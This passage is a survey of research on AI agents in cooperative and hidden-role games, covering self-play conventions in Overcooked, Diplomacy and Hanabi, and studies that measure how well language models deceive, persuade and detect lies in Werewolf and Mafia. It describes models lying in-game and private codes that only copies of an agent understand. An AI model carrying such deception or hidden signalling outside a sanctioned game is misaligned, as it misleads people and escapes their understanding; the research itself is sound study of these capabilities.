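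The effect of a mistake also depends on whether the other player is an opponent or a teammate. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny games. In the competitive one, the agent expects 3 points, and a human opponent's mistake raises this to 7. In the cooperative one, the agent expects 8 points if its partner makes the best move, and the partner's mistake cuts this to 1. Planning for a perfect player is therefore safe against an opponent, whose mistakes can only help the agent, but risky with a teammate, whose mistakes can ruin the plan.

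Until Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition in *Hidden-Role Games*, it wasn't clear what an equilibrium should mean for games such as Werewolf. The usual definition, Nash equilibrium, requires only that no player could do better by changing strategy alone, which is too weak for a team. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in some countries and driving on the right is one in others, because no driver gains by switching alone, but a driver who brings the habits of one country to the other will crash.

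Carminati and colleagues instead look for the village's best joint strategy, assuming that the werewolves know it and respond as well as they can. Who commits first matters here, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game. If the werewolves had to commit to a strategy first, the villagers could agree on a password that the werewolves didn't know, have everyone say it on the first day, and expose the werewolves immediately.

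The best strategies may also look little like ordinary conversation. Carminati and colleagues expect them to include cryptographic protocols. Braverman and colleagues' method of picking a victim from numbers that everyone announces already resembles one. It works when the other villagers know the scheme, but a lone agent that called out a number while playing with people would mainly attract suspicion.

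### A code phrase that only copies understand

An invented example shows how self-play training can teach an agent the wrong way to communicate with people. Suppose one of two suspects is a werewolf, and a single villager's vote will decide the game. The seer knows which suspect it is and can tell the villager in two ways. It can use a code, saying "I slept well" to accuse the suspect with the lower number and "I slept badly" to accuse the other. Or it can say plainly, "I am the seer, and Player 5 is a werewolf." Copies of the agent always decode the phrase, but people don't realize it means anything and have to guess. Both copies and people believe the plain statement 90% of the time.

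| Seer's message | Village wins if a copy decides | Village wins if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Code phrase | 100% | 50% |
| Plain statement | 90% | 90% |

Self-play training leads the agent to adopt the code because it raises the agent's win rate among copies by 10 percentage points. The code lowers its win rate with people by 40 points, but the agent's games with copies would show only the increase.

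Training with a mixture of partners can change which strategy the agent learns. If a share q of its partners understand the code and the rest guess, an agent using the code wins q + 0.5(1 − q) of its games, which is better than 90% only if q is above 0.8. The agent would learn to abandon the code once more than one partner in five failed to understand it. Those partners wouldn't have to be people, which is the main argument for population-based training.

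The example overstates how well the code would work, because in same-model play the werewolves are copies too. They would know the phrase and could use it to accuse an innocent player. Private codes should therefore be less useful in Werewolf than in a purely cooperative game.

An agent can fail with people even when no convention, such as an arbitrary code, is involved. A person may do something harmless that never came up in training, and the agent may respond badly because the situation is new. Copies also share blind spots. If an agent never detects a certain kind of lie, training against copies doesn't penalize telling it or reward catching it. Training can also shift a language model toward a style of talking that works on other agents, even if people find it odd or unconvincing and no phrase has a secret meaning.

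These problems need different remedies, so it matters which one is at work. A poor win rate with people doesn't reveal that by itself.

### Overcooked: a partner who won't make way

In the version of Overcooked built by Carroll and colleagues, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it. Both earn 20 points for each soup, so neither has a reason to deceive the other. The researchers trained one agent by self-play and another with a population of three agents. To train a "human-aware" agent, they recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, built a model that imitated the players in half of those games, and let the agent practice with the model.

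The self-play agent did very well when paired with itself but much worse with a second imitation model, made from the other half of the recordings. Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with only one kind of agent. Teams with the human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the better of the other two kinds of team in the rest.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the imitation model. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the imitation model couldn't do. They also removed 41 games, including some in which people ignored the cooking to see how the agent would react. With all games included, the human-aware agent's advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

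In one Overcooked kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it went around in only one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

Both failures look like clashes of convention, but many failures in Overcooked may have a simpler cause, which is that a new partner creates situations the agent never saw in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, a bulb lights up whose number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always work out what she saw without agreeing on a code with her. Yet Bobs trained by self-play failed with new Alices, because each had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained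 with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all the new Alices.

To test this explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately and then paired them with each other. They repeated the training with practice games that started from situations seen in such pairings. Each agent still practiced only with itself, so it couldn't develop a shared convention with the others.

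| Kitchen | Usual training: with itself / with a stranger | Wider training: with itself / with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In Counter Circuit, a pair of strangers delivered about three soups after the usual training and seven after the wider training. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the trouble in Overcooked. Their results for Forced Coordination strongly support this, since the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners fell from 61 points to about 8. In Coordination Ring, where two cooks get in each other's way unless they go around in the same direction, the gap fell only from 118 to 71. A clash of conventions may explain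 part of the remaining gap.

The researchers then built a new version of the game in which one cook may know something the other doesn't, such as the recipe. Familiarity with more situations was no longer enough in this version. Werewolf is closer to this version, because its players have to share hidden information before they can act on it.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found a way to prepare an agent to work with people by training it only with other agents. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, 32 agents first train separately by self-play, and the researchers save an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then trains with all 96 versions, which stay fixed. Because these partners come from separate training runs and different stages of training, they vary in both conventions and skill.

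In a test with 114 people, teams delivered more soups with this agent than with a self-play agent, an agent trained in an ordinary population, or a human-aware agent. People also preferred it as a partner, although its lead over the human-aware agent was narrow. The human-aware agent had little data to learn from, since its model of people came from half of only five recorded games per kitchen. The result shows that human data isn't always necessary, but more of it might have reversed the ranking.

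The weaker versions were the most valuable part of the pool. When the partner was a model imitating people, the team delivered 10.6 soups per game if the agent had trained with the full method, and 4.7 if it had trained only with fully trained partners. Increasing the number of original agents from 32 to 128 raised the full method's score only from 10.6 to 10.8. People stood still much more than expert agents did, so practice with clumsy partners probably prepared the agent to play with people.

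The pool that Zelai Xu and colleagues used for Werewolf follows the same reasoning, though their comparison with plain self-play was too small to show a benefit. Variety may also be harder to produce in a game of conversation, because a half-trained language model doesn't necessarily argue like a human beginner, whereas a half-trained Overcooked agent is slow in much the same way as a beginner.

### Diplomacy: strong players who don't fit together

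Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. In the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages, but they still need allies. One player's army can support another's attack, and the support counts only if the two orders match exactly. If nobody wins outright, the score of player i is

Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ²,

where Cᵢ is the number of centers that player i holds. Seven equally good players would average one-seventh each, or 14.3%.

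Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA for this seven-player game, again without data from human games. They compared it with SearchBot, an earlier agent that learned from human play, and with an agent that started from human play and then improved through self-play. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another.

| One player | Six players | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
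| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The most revealing games are those between the two versions of DORA, which were trained by the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each version did badly when it played against six copies of the other. This strongly suggests that they had learned incompatible ways of playing, because if one had simply been better, it should have scored above 14.3%.

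The agent that started from human play did extremely well with SearchBots, so self-play training doesn't have to make an agent incompatible with human-like players. But the researchers had restricted this agent's training by using a network trained on human games to suggest moves throughout, and by stopping the training early. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* later reported that a similar agent, which also started from human play but then trained freely, moved away from human play as training continued.

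To prevent this, the 2022 study subtracts a penalty for leaving human play from the agent's expected score:

ũ(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a)).

Here u(π) is the expected score of the agent's strategy π, given how the others play. The agent chooses move a with probability π(a), and a model of human players assigns that move probability τ(a). The distance D is zero if the agent plays exactly like the model and large if the agent relies on moves that people almost never make. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

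Suppose people in the invented seer's position would make the plain statement half the time and use the code phrase once in 1,000 times. Always using the code instead of the plain statement raises the expected score among copies from 0.9 to 1, but it also raises D from ln 2, about 0.7, to ln 1,000, about 6.9. The added penalty outweighs the gain if λ is more than 0.1/6.2, or about 0.016. The agent then prefers the plain statement, even if it practices only with copies.

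The researchers used this penalty to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. When planning, Diplodocus models players as following human habits to different degrees, but it chooses its own moves with a small λ. It can therefore plan for human-like play from others without being limited to such play itself.

In a tournament, 62 people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was an agent, but not which one. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%. BRBot, which had trained with models that imitate people, averaged 23%, and DORA averaged 13%. Each agent played 50 games, so the margins of error are about 6 to 8 points.

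Diplodocus was clearly better than DORA with people, but it may not have been better than BRBot. The tournament is therefore good evidence for using human games in training, but weaker evidence for this particular penalty. DORA's method had produced an agent that beat top players in two-player games, but in the seven-player game with people, DORA was roughly average, with a score close to an equal share.

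### Hanabi: measuring what a hint means

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, makes conventions easier to study because players communicate through a small set of hints. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and a hint can reveal only the color or number of a partner's cards. Carroll and colleagues describe self-play agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, a meaning a human partner would not guess.

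In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues tested many training methods with stand-ins for human players. The stand-ins learned from more than 100,000 two-player games on an online platform, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from how people play. They scored about 22.8 when playing with each other and predicted a person's next move 63% of the time.

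| Agent | Average score with a human-like partner |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 |
| Human-aware agent, using 1,858 human games | 19.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 |
| Self-play | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the players' conventions | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 |

Off-belief learning, which uses no human games, starts with an agent that interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns only the literal content of a hint. The next agent interprets moves as if the first agent had made them, and so on. Conventions can develop, but they build on the literal meaning of hints rather than on accidents of one training run.

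Fictitious Co-Play did much worse, even with a pool of 144 partners. Partners with a range of skill levels may be enough for Overcooked but cover too few of the conventions possible in Hanabi. The human-aware agent's score rose to 22.6 when its training used the whole collection of human games.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. It did better after reading about the conventions, though, which suggests that part of its trouble was not knowing what its partner's hints meant. All these scores come from games with stand-ins for human players, and Dizdarević and colleagues call for tests with people to confirm them.

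In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured the conventions themselves. For every card played, they calculated the chance of a mistake from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compared the average with what happened:

convention gap = predicted rate of mistakes − actual rate of mistakes.

A large gap means that players learned more from the hints than their literal content. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for the first level of off-belief learning, 21.7 for the fifth level and 26.2 for people. Much of the fifth level's gap came from cards played right after a hint about their color. Based on the hints' literal content, 41% of these plays should have been mistakes, but fewer than 1% were, so a color hint had evidently come to mean "play this card".

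People used color hints in the same way, but they could also hint at one card to tell a partner to play a different one, a convention the agents almost entirely lacked. In 193 cases, a person played a card with no hints on it right after a color hint about another card. Taken literally, the hints implied a 70% risk of a mistake, but the actual rate was 6%. The fifth-level agents seldom used this convention but still averaged 24.2 points per game, compared with 18.5 for the people, so an agent can outscore people without understanding a signal they regularly use.

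These players came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so their habits aren't typical of people in general. Likewise, a Werewolf agent that fits in with one group of regular players might confuse another.

### Evidence from Werewolf itself

Language models have an advantage over DORA, which was trained without human data, because they start with human language and many human habits. The agent built by Zelai Xu and colleagues did about as well as the human participants without training on records of human games, so failure with people isn't inevitable. But the Diplomacy research also shows that an agent that starts out playing like people can lose that similarity if nothing in its further training preserves it.

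The best-supported explanation in Werewolf is shared blind spots, such as the plain agents' preference for killing player 0 and the block voting of Wu and colleagues' werewolves. It is less certain that people win more often because they notice these habits, since no study has measured how much they gain by exploiting a particular one.

The rebuilt version of Wu and colleagues' agent stopped working when a hunter replaced the guard, which is some direct evidence of trouble with unfamiliar situations. But that was a change of rules, and human players might cause different problems. Researchers could test this as Gessler and colleagues did, by starting practice games from positions reached in games with people and checking whether the agent's results with new people improved.

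Private conventions are possible in Werewolf, at least for simpler agents. In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) gave learning agents a signal they could use to communicate, which greatly increased one class of players' chances of winning. Those agents weren't language models, and the result doesn't show how people would have coped with the signals. None of the language-model studies described so far has demonstrated a private code, so its role in them is only an inference. A direct test would present the same speeches by AI seers to copies of the model and to people, and compare how often each group voted for the right player. The exact measure used for Hanabi wouldn't work, because an accusation in Werewolf has no fixed literal probability of being true.

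Drift from human language in Werewolf is also only an inference, and the risk is greatest when training changes the language model itself. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar (2025) trained models this way for a game based on Among Us, without human demonstrations, and rewarded messages according to how much they influenced other agents. The discussions were in natural language, but this kind of reward doesn't distinguish an argument that would persuade anyone from one that works only on similar models.

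## Records of model-only games compared with records of human games

Most of the studies so far judged agents by who won. Researchers can also compare what players said in games played only by AI agents with what players said in games played only by people. One group that did this concluded in January 2026 that language models deceive better than people. Three months earlier, another group had found that models were weak at reasoning about deceit when asked to match the choices of expert players on television.

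### What each kind of record contains

Records of model-only games are cheap to collect and can be very complete. Researchers can save every prompt and private message, then replay a moment with one thing changed, whereas a person would remember the first time. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analyzed 5,404 public speeches from 150 Chinese Werewolf games between 12 models. They also gave six models the same public conversations and had each speak once as a villager and once as a werewolf posing as a villager. The models used more words expressing certainty as werewolves.

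In the 150 games, werewolves used more words of certainty and more words of uncertainty than plain villagers did. Cui and colleagues point out that without human players for comparison, they can't tell whether this is a habit of language models or how anyone talks when playing a werewolf.

Human-only data show how people talk, but the way they talk depends on the setting. The players in FanLang-9 spoke aloud on an online platform, while *The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018) comes from a forum, where players can reread everything before they answer. Neither dataset includes a record of what the players were thinking.

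Neither kind of record shows how people and models respond to each other, and researchers can't work this out by averaging the two. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had players describe an abstract shape to random partners for 40 rounds and measured how similar their final descriptions were. Similarity was 0.695 in a group with no agents. It was 8% higher when agents made up an eighth of the group, 23% lower when they made up a third, and back up to 0.725 when they made up three-quarters. The group with the fewest agents had only three, implying about 24 players, so some of these differences may reflect the particular people involved. Observing these responses directly in hidden-role games requires records of mixed games, such as LLMafia.

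### A model that looks for the mafia

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared people and models playing a version of Mafia without a seer or doctor. They ran 35 games, each with ten copies of GPT-4o, two of which were the mafia. Each agent could choose at any moment to speak or wait, so there was no fixed speaking order.

The human games came from *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), for which Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero recruited 460 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The players communicated by text chat. Kao and colleagues used 28 of the 44 published games and dropped the rest because players hadn't voted or had run into technical problems.

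Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, acted as a detector. It read each game up to the end of a given day and predicted which two players were the mafia. The original games included an announcement of each player's role after they were voted out, so Kao and colleagues deleted these announcements to keep the detector from reading the answer. They treated low accuracy as a sign of good deception.

A random guess is right surprisingly often. If the detector picks two of N players, the chance that at least one is in the mafia is

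P(N) = 1 − (N − 2)(N − 3) / (N(N − 1)),

which is 38% for ten players.

| Transcript up to | Agents: at least one found | People: at least one found | Agents: both found | People: both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 | 0% | 11% |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 | 9% | 11% |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 | 13% | 17% |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 | 22% | 13% |
| All transcripts | 52% of 111 | 59% of 87 | 8% | 13% |
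| Random guess | 38% | 40% | 2% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues concluded that models blend in better than people and therefore deceive more effectively. They wrote that the result held regardless of the day, although on day 4 the detector did better on the model-only games than on the human games.

The sample is too small to support the conclusion. The overall gap in finding at least one mafia member is about 6 percentage points, and the margin of error would be about 14 points even if all 198 transcripts were independent. They aren't independent, because the same game appears up to four times, and counting each game once would give a margin of about 25 points. Random guessing was also slightly more likely to succeed in the human games, and accounting for this reduces the gap to about 4 points.

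### Other reasons the mafia might be hard to find

A larger sample might confirm the gap, but it wouldn't show that deception was the cause, because the agents also wrote far more than the people did. Their average game had 269 messages of 110 words (roughly 29,500 words in total), compared with 73 messages of 6 words (roughly 430) in the human games. Each day lasted two and a half minutes, so the agents produced about 3,700 words a minute, faster than any human player could have read.

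Kao and colleagues considered whether such long transcripts had overwhelmed the detector, but rejected the idea because accuracy rose as the detector saw more days. But later days also bring more votes and deaths. In the agents' games, the mafia could kill only bystanders, so every night victim was innocent. A detector that ruled out these victims and guessed among everyone else would improve from 38% on day 1 to 52% on day 4 without reading the conversation.

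Seeing the votes also helped GPT-4 identify mafia members. Yoo and Kim (2024), in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, tested GPT-4 on 15 games from the same human collection. The model found at least one mafia member in 81% of transcripts when the votes were included and 65% when they were not.

The rules may also have favored the detector in the human games. The agents' games began with a day, whereas Yoo and Kim describe the human games as beginning at night. If so, a human transcript contained one more player who was certainly a bystander at every stage, which would add about 4 points to a guesser's score on day 1 of a ten-player game and 8 on day 4. The detector's advantage on the human games was largest on day 1, when the agents' games had no night victims yet.

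The human players had little reason to play well. They received $2.50 whether they won or lost, and anyone eliminated went straight to the end and got paid. In the full collection, 69 of 334 bystanders never said anything, compared with 3 of 87 mafia members. Ibraheem and colleagues left silent players out of their own tests because they were "easy to classify without considering language". Kao and colleagues don't mention doing the same. If a detector ruled out two silent bystanders in a ten-player game, its chance of naming a mafia member at random would rise from 38% to 46%, which is more than the gap between agents and people. The human mafia may have been easier to find partly because some bystanders were barely playing.

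The detector is another problem, because it is a language model judging text by another model from the same company. It might treat the other model's style as natural and therefore innocent, or misread short human messages full of typos. Nobody knows which way this would push the result. The choice of detector matters. On Yoo and Kim's human transcripts, GPT-3.5 found at least one mafia member only 42% of the time, about half as often as GPT-4. When Cui and colleagues had five models guess whether each of 480 speeches came from a werewolf or a villager, accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%. Kao and colleagues could check their result with several detectors and with human readers.

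Even a perfect detector would measure how much the mafia differ from the bystanders, not how well they lie. Ten copies of GPT-4o tend to write alike, so a mafia member can blend in without special skill, as a werewolf did in the published Tsinghua game. Kao and colleagues also count everything the mafia say as a lie, including true statements and greetings.

The other players' votes would be better evidence, since those players are the ones the mafia have to fool. Yoo and Kim calculated that human bystanders voted for a mafia member about 30% of the time. Kao and colleagues don't report the equivalent figure for their agents, or how often the mafia won in the agents' games.

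### Television experts as the standard

In *Beyond Survival*, Song and colleagues used games played by much stronger human players. Their data set, WereBench, contains more than 100 hours of *Panda Kill*, a Werewolf television show. It covers 48 players and over 80 games under 15 versions of the rules. Annotators matched each speech to its speaker, reconstructed the votes and night actions, and marked decisive moments involving the winning side's most valuable player.

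The accompanying test, WereAlign, turns these moments into multiple-choice questions. The model Gemini-2.5-Pro drafts a question from the valuable player's point of view, using what was public at the time. Annotators then write the right answer by describing in general terms what that player said and did next.

A language model produces the wrong answers in two ways. It may change the situation, for example by swapping players' roles or hiding an important clue, and work out the best move for the altered game. Or it may keep the real situation but use bad reasoning, such as trusting a player just for being friendly. People check the results, and each final question has nine options.

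One question concerns Player 7, a werewolf who can kill two players a night once all its teammates are gone. The rules let a werewolf end the day by revealing itself and leaving the game. In the right answer, Player 7 hints that a teammate should do this at once, and publicly points out the two remaining players with special roles as targets. In one wrong answer, Player 7 leaves instead, which would waste the double kill.

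Here are the scores of seven of the 15 models, along with the average for all 15.

| Model | Inferring roles | Strategy | Deception | Persuasion | Trade-offs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62% | 77% | 70% | 88% | 64% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 68% | 54% | 78% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 66% | 53% | 80% | 52% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 67% | 46% | 74% | 46% | 56% |
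| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 53% | 43% | 60% | 46% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 56% | 43% | 54% | 45% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 28% | 38% | 23% | 35% | 34% | 32% |
| All 15 models | 44% | 59% | 46% | 62% | 45% | 51% |

Eight of the 15 models scored below 50%. GPT-5-nano scored 32%, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing among nine options, though Song and colleagues describe its score as close to random. Inferring roles was, on average, as hard for the models as deception and trade-offs, the two difficulties the paper emphasizes. All these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

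Gemini-2.5-Pro's large lead is also doubtful because the model helped write the test. On two other tasks, which had no generated options to choose from, it came second at matching the valuable player's vote and fifth at identifying the opposing side.

### Is the winner's choice the right answer?

A strong player's decision is a more specific standard than a win rate, but a situation may have several good moves, and a winner's move may have been lucky. If two werewolves are still alive and the strong player votes for one, a model that votes for the other gets no credit, although it has also found a werewolf. For the trade-off questions, the right answer is a consequence that actually followed, so these questions partly test whether a model can guess what happened next.

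The models may also have had less information than the player they had to match. Song and colleagues say their prompts withheld hidden roles. If those roles included the player's own and those of teammates, a model answering as Player 7 would have had to infer from the question that it was a werewolf.

Human scores on the same questions would make the results much easier to interpret. If other experts agreed with the valuable player only 60% of the time, GPT-5 would already be at their level. Several experts could also rate every option, so that a model got credit for any move most considered good.

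Television experts aren't typical players either. They perform for an audience, and a beginner might miss a subtle hint that works on a professional. Song and colleagues selected games partly for entertainment value, and they acknowledge that a single program may not represent other styles of play. An agent that joined an ordinary online game would also have to deal with the idle talk and disconnected players that they criticize in FanLang-9.

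Song and colleagues also argue that games between models produce rigid, templated speech. In one of their examples, an agent says it is sad that a player died and urges everyone to find the seer and witch quickly. The criticism fits the early transcripts, but a few examples can't show how common such speech is or whether self-play causes it. The same model, given the same instructions, might sound just as formulaic with people. WereAlign can't be used to test this because its models choose from written options and never produce a speech.

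In a student project, *The Werewolf Among Us*, Jonnalagadda and Jones (2025) compared how people and models try to persuade. The models relied mostly on calls to action, while people used a wider mix of questions, accusations and defenses. However, the people played versions with only one round of discussion, and the models played the classic game over several in-game days.

Song and colleagues came closer to showing how models react to human speech in an experiment that replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries. The summaries raised the scores of Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on votes and roles by about three points. Song and colleagues suspect that models sometimes treat a persuasive player's words as instructions. But GPT-5-nano did slightly worse with the summaries, and none of the models could reply to the players.

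### Changing only the players

Researchers have already run closely matched comparisons in simpler games. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) used a game in which each player picks a number and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden total. They gave models the same group sizes, totals and kinds of feedback as in an earlier experiment with people. In medium-sized groups that learned how far off they were, people took an average of 8.7 rounds and DeepSeek-V3.1 took 8.4. Despite these similar scores, people and models played differently. Some 12% of the people, but none of the models, kept the same number for an entire game, leaving the others to adjust.

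A matched Mafia experiment would need to remove the differences between the two sets of games that Kao and colleagues used.

| | Agents' games | Human games | Matched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 10 | 7 to 12 | 10 |
| First phase | Day | Night, according to Yoo and Kim | Day |
| Average message | 110 words | 6 words | Same limit for everyone |
| Incentive to win | Goal stated in the prompt | Goal stated, but flat pay | Same stated goal, plus a bonus for people |

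For a fair comparison, humans and models would use the same text chat and speak in the same order, so that fast writers couldn't dominate. Researchers would also apply the same rule for dropping games to the human and model-only records.

Speech length is hard to match without changing how players talk. The platform in Cui and colleagues' study cut off speeches at 240 characters, and 22% reached or nearly reached that limit. Researchers could run some games with a limit close to the length people naturally write and others with a looser one, then see whether the results differ. They can match incentives only roughly, since a cash bonus motivates people but not a model.

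All-human and all-model games differ in both the mafia and the bystanders, so a gap in how often the mafia are caught could come from better liars or worse detectives. Games with model mafia and human bystanders, and games with human mafia and model bystanders, would separate these explanations. If human bystanders caught two human mafia members more often than two model ones, the difference would have to come from the mafia.

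Players shouldn't know which of them are models, because people might distrust a player just for being a model. In a word-guessing game, *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) assigned each round at random to a person or a model, gave both the same instructions and feedback, and didn't tell people that AI might be involved.

In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), He, Huang and colleagues took a step toward this design by putting one person in eight-player Werewolf games with seven models. They ran only ten games with the person on each side, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

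The main obstacle is recruiting enough human players. To distinguish a gap of 6 points from chance, researchers would need about 470 games of each kind, and the all-human games alone would have 4,700 seats to fill.

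## From copies to rivals: tournaments between different models

In the tournament run by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games, compared with 37% against copies of the same model. Cross-play can show that results depend on the opponent in this way. Whether it can replace tests with people is less clear, because the opponents are still language models.

### The same werewolves against different villages

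The table shows the werewolves' win rate when each model played against copies of itself. The last column, from the tournament, shows the share of each model's votes that went to a werewolf when it was playing for the village. A random vote would have picked a werewolf about 40% of the time.

| Model | Werewolves win against copies | Deals | Margin of error | Village votes for a werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
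| GPT-5-mini | 37% | 60 | ±12 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 30 | ±18 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 30 | ±15 | 67% |
| Gemma3-27B | 50% | 60 | ±13 | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 60 | ±12 | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 90% | 60 | ±8 | 59% |
| Gemma3-4B | 77% | 60 | ±11 | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 60 | ±11 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 60 | ±13 | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58% | 60 | ±12 | 16% |

He and colleagues conclude that the side with the advantage depends on the model. The most extreme results support this, since under the same rules the village had the advantage with GPT-5-mini and the werewolves had it with Gemma3-12B. But for four of the ten models, the margin of error includes 50%, so it is unclear which side had the advantage.

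The two models with the most accurate villagers had the least successful werewolves, as one would expect. The four smallest models' villagers voted no better than chance, but the same models' werewolves also played badly, so they still lost some games. Qwen3-1.7B's werewolves cast 36% of their votes against their own partner, compared with roughly 25% expected from random voting. GPT-5-mini's werewolves never voted against their partner.

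GPT-5-mini's low figure could also mean that copies are unusually good at seeing through each other. The tournament results offer a rough check. Let L(p) be the log-odds of a win rate p, and suppose again that the skill of the two sides adds up on this scale. Then

L(same-model rate) = L(its werewolves against other villages) + L(other werewolves against its village) − L(other werewolves against other villages).

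The three rates on the right are about 89%, 4% and 58%, so GPT-5-mini's werewolves should win about 20% of games against copies. Each model played only 27 tournament games on each side, and one more loss by GPT-5-mini's village would have raised this prediction to about 30%. The werewolves actually won 37% of games against copies, which is no lower than either prediction, so strong villagers are enough to explain the result.

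### How a tournament produces ratings

Most of these tournaments use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two competitors have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. A program uses the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that best fit all the results together. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would leave the expected win rates the same.

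A model can be good at lying but poor at detecting lies, which a single rating would not show. He and colleagues therefore also rated each model separately as the werewolves and as the village. Two models' werewolf ratings can be compared directly because both played against much the same villages, but comparing a model's werewolf rating with its own village rating also requires knowing how much the rules favor each side. He and colleagues estimated this from games in which every player moved at random. Eight of the ten models had a higher rating as werewolves, but random players had a similar advantage in that role. With that advantage subtracted, the average gap was only 23 points, in the village's favor.

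*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), from Google, was an early tournament between different models. Its eight players bid for the chance to speak, so a model also had to decide when speaking was worthwhile. He et al. note that its games mostly paired models from the same family, which made it only a small step from same-model play.

In 2025 the AI company Foaster built on that design with a round-robin between seven models from several developers. Each game had six players, who first elected a mayor to break tied votes. Foaster rated each model separately as werewolf and villager, and in some games it recorded how players intended to vote before and after each speech. Those records measure persuasion more directly than wins do, because they can show which speech changed a player's mind.

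GPT-5 came first by a wide margin, but the order below it was much less certain. Each pair of models played ten matches, so each model played about 30 games as the werewolves, and the margin of error was more than 100 rating points. Kimi-K2's werewolf rating of 1168 was therefore not meaningfully higher than Grok-4's 1134.

Two of Foaster's games show how the same style can succeed against one village and fail against another. Grok-4's werewolves tended to defend each other and push the same argument. In one game, a seer played by GPT-OSS-120B exposed one of them. That werewolf claimed to be the real seer, its partner backed the claim, and a confused villager helped them vote out the seer. In the other game, a village of Qwen3 models noticed two players defending each other and voting together, so it eliminated one and the witch poisoned the other. Wu and colleagues thought that people had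 caught their werewolves because the werewolves voted together in a similar way, and in this game other models noticed the pattern too.

### Game Arena: different models on the same side

In He and colleagues' tournament, one model played the whole village and another played both werewolves. *Game Arena*, from Google and its data-science competition site Kaggle, mixes models within each side, so a model also has to cooperate with different models. Each game has two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four plain villagers. Players speak in turn for up to two rounds and then vote one after another. The moderator reveals the role of anyone who dies, which gives the village more reliable information than in many earlier studies.

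The designers had tested their rule changes in games between copies of Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They attributed the village's early advantage to a simple plan in which the seer reveals itself immediately and the doctor protects it every night. Barring the doctor from self-protection lowered the village's win rate only from 73.4% to 72.4%. The rate fell to 60.6% when the designers also kept the speaking and voting order constant and made tied votes eliminate nobody. Under the final rules, which rotate the order and stop the doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, the village won 56.7% of games.

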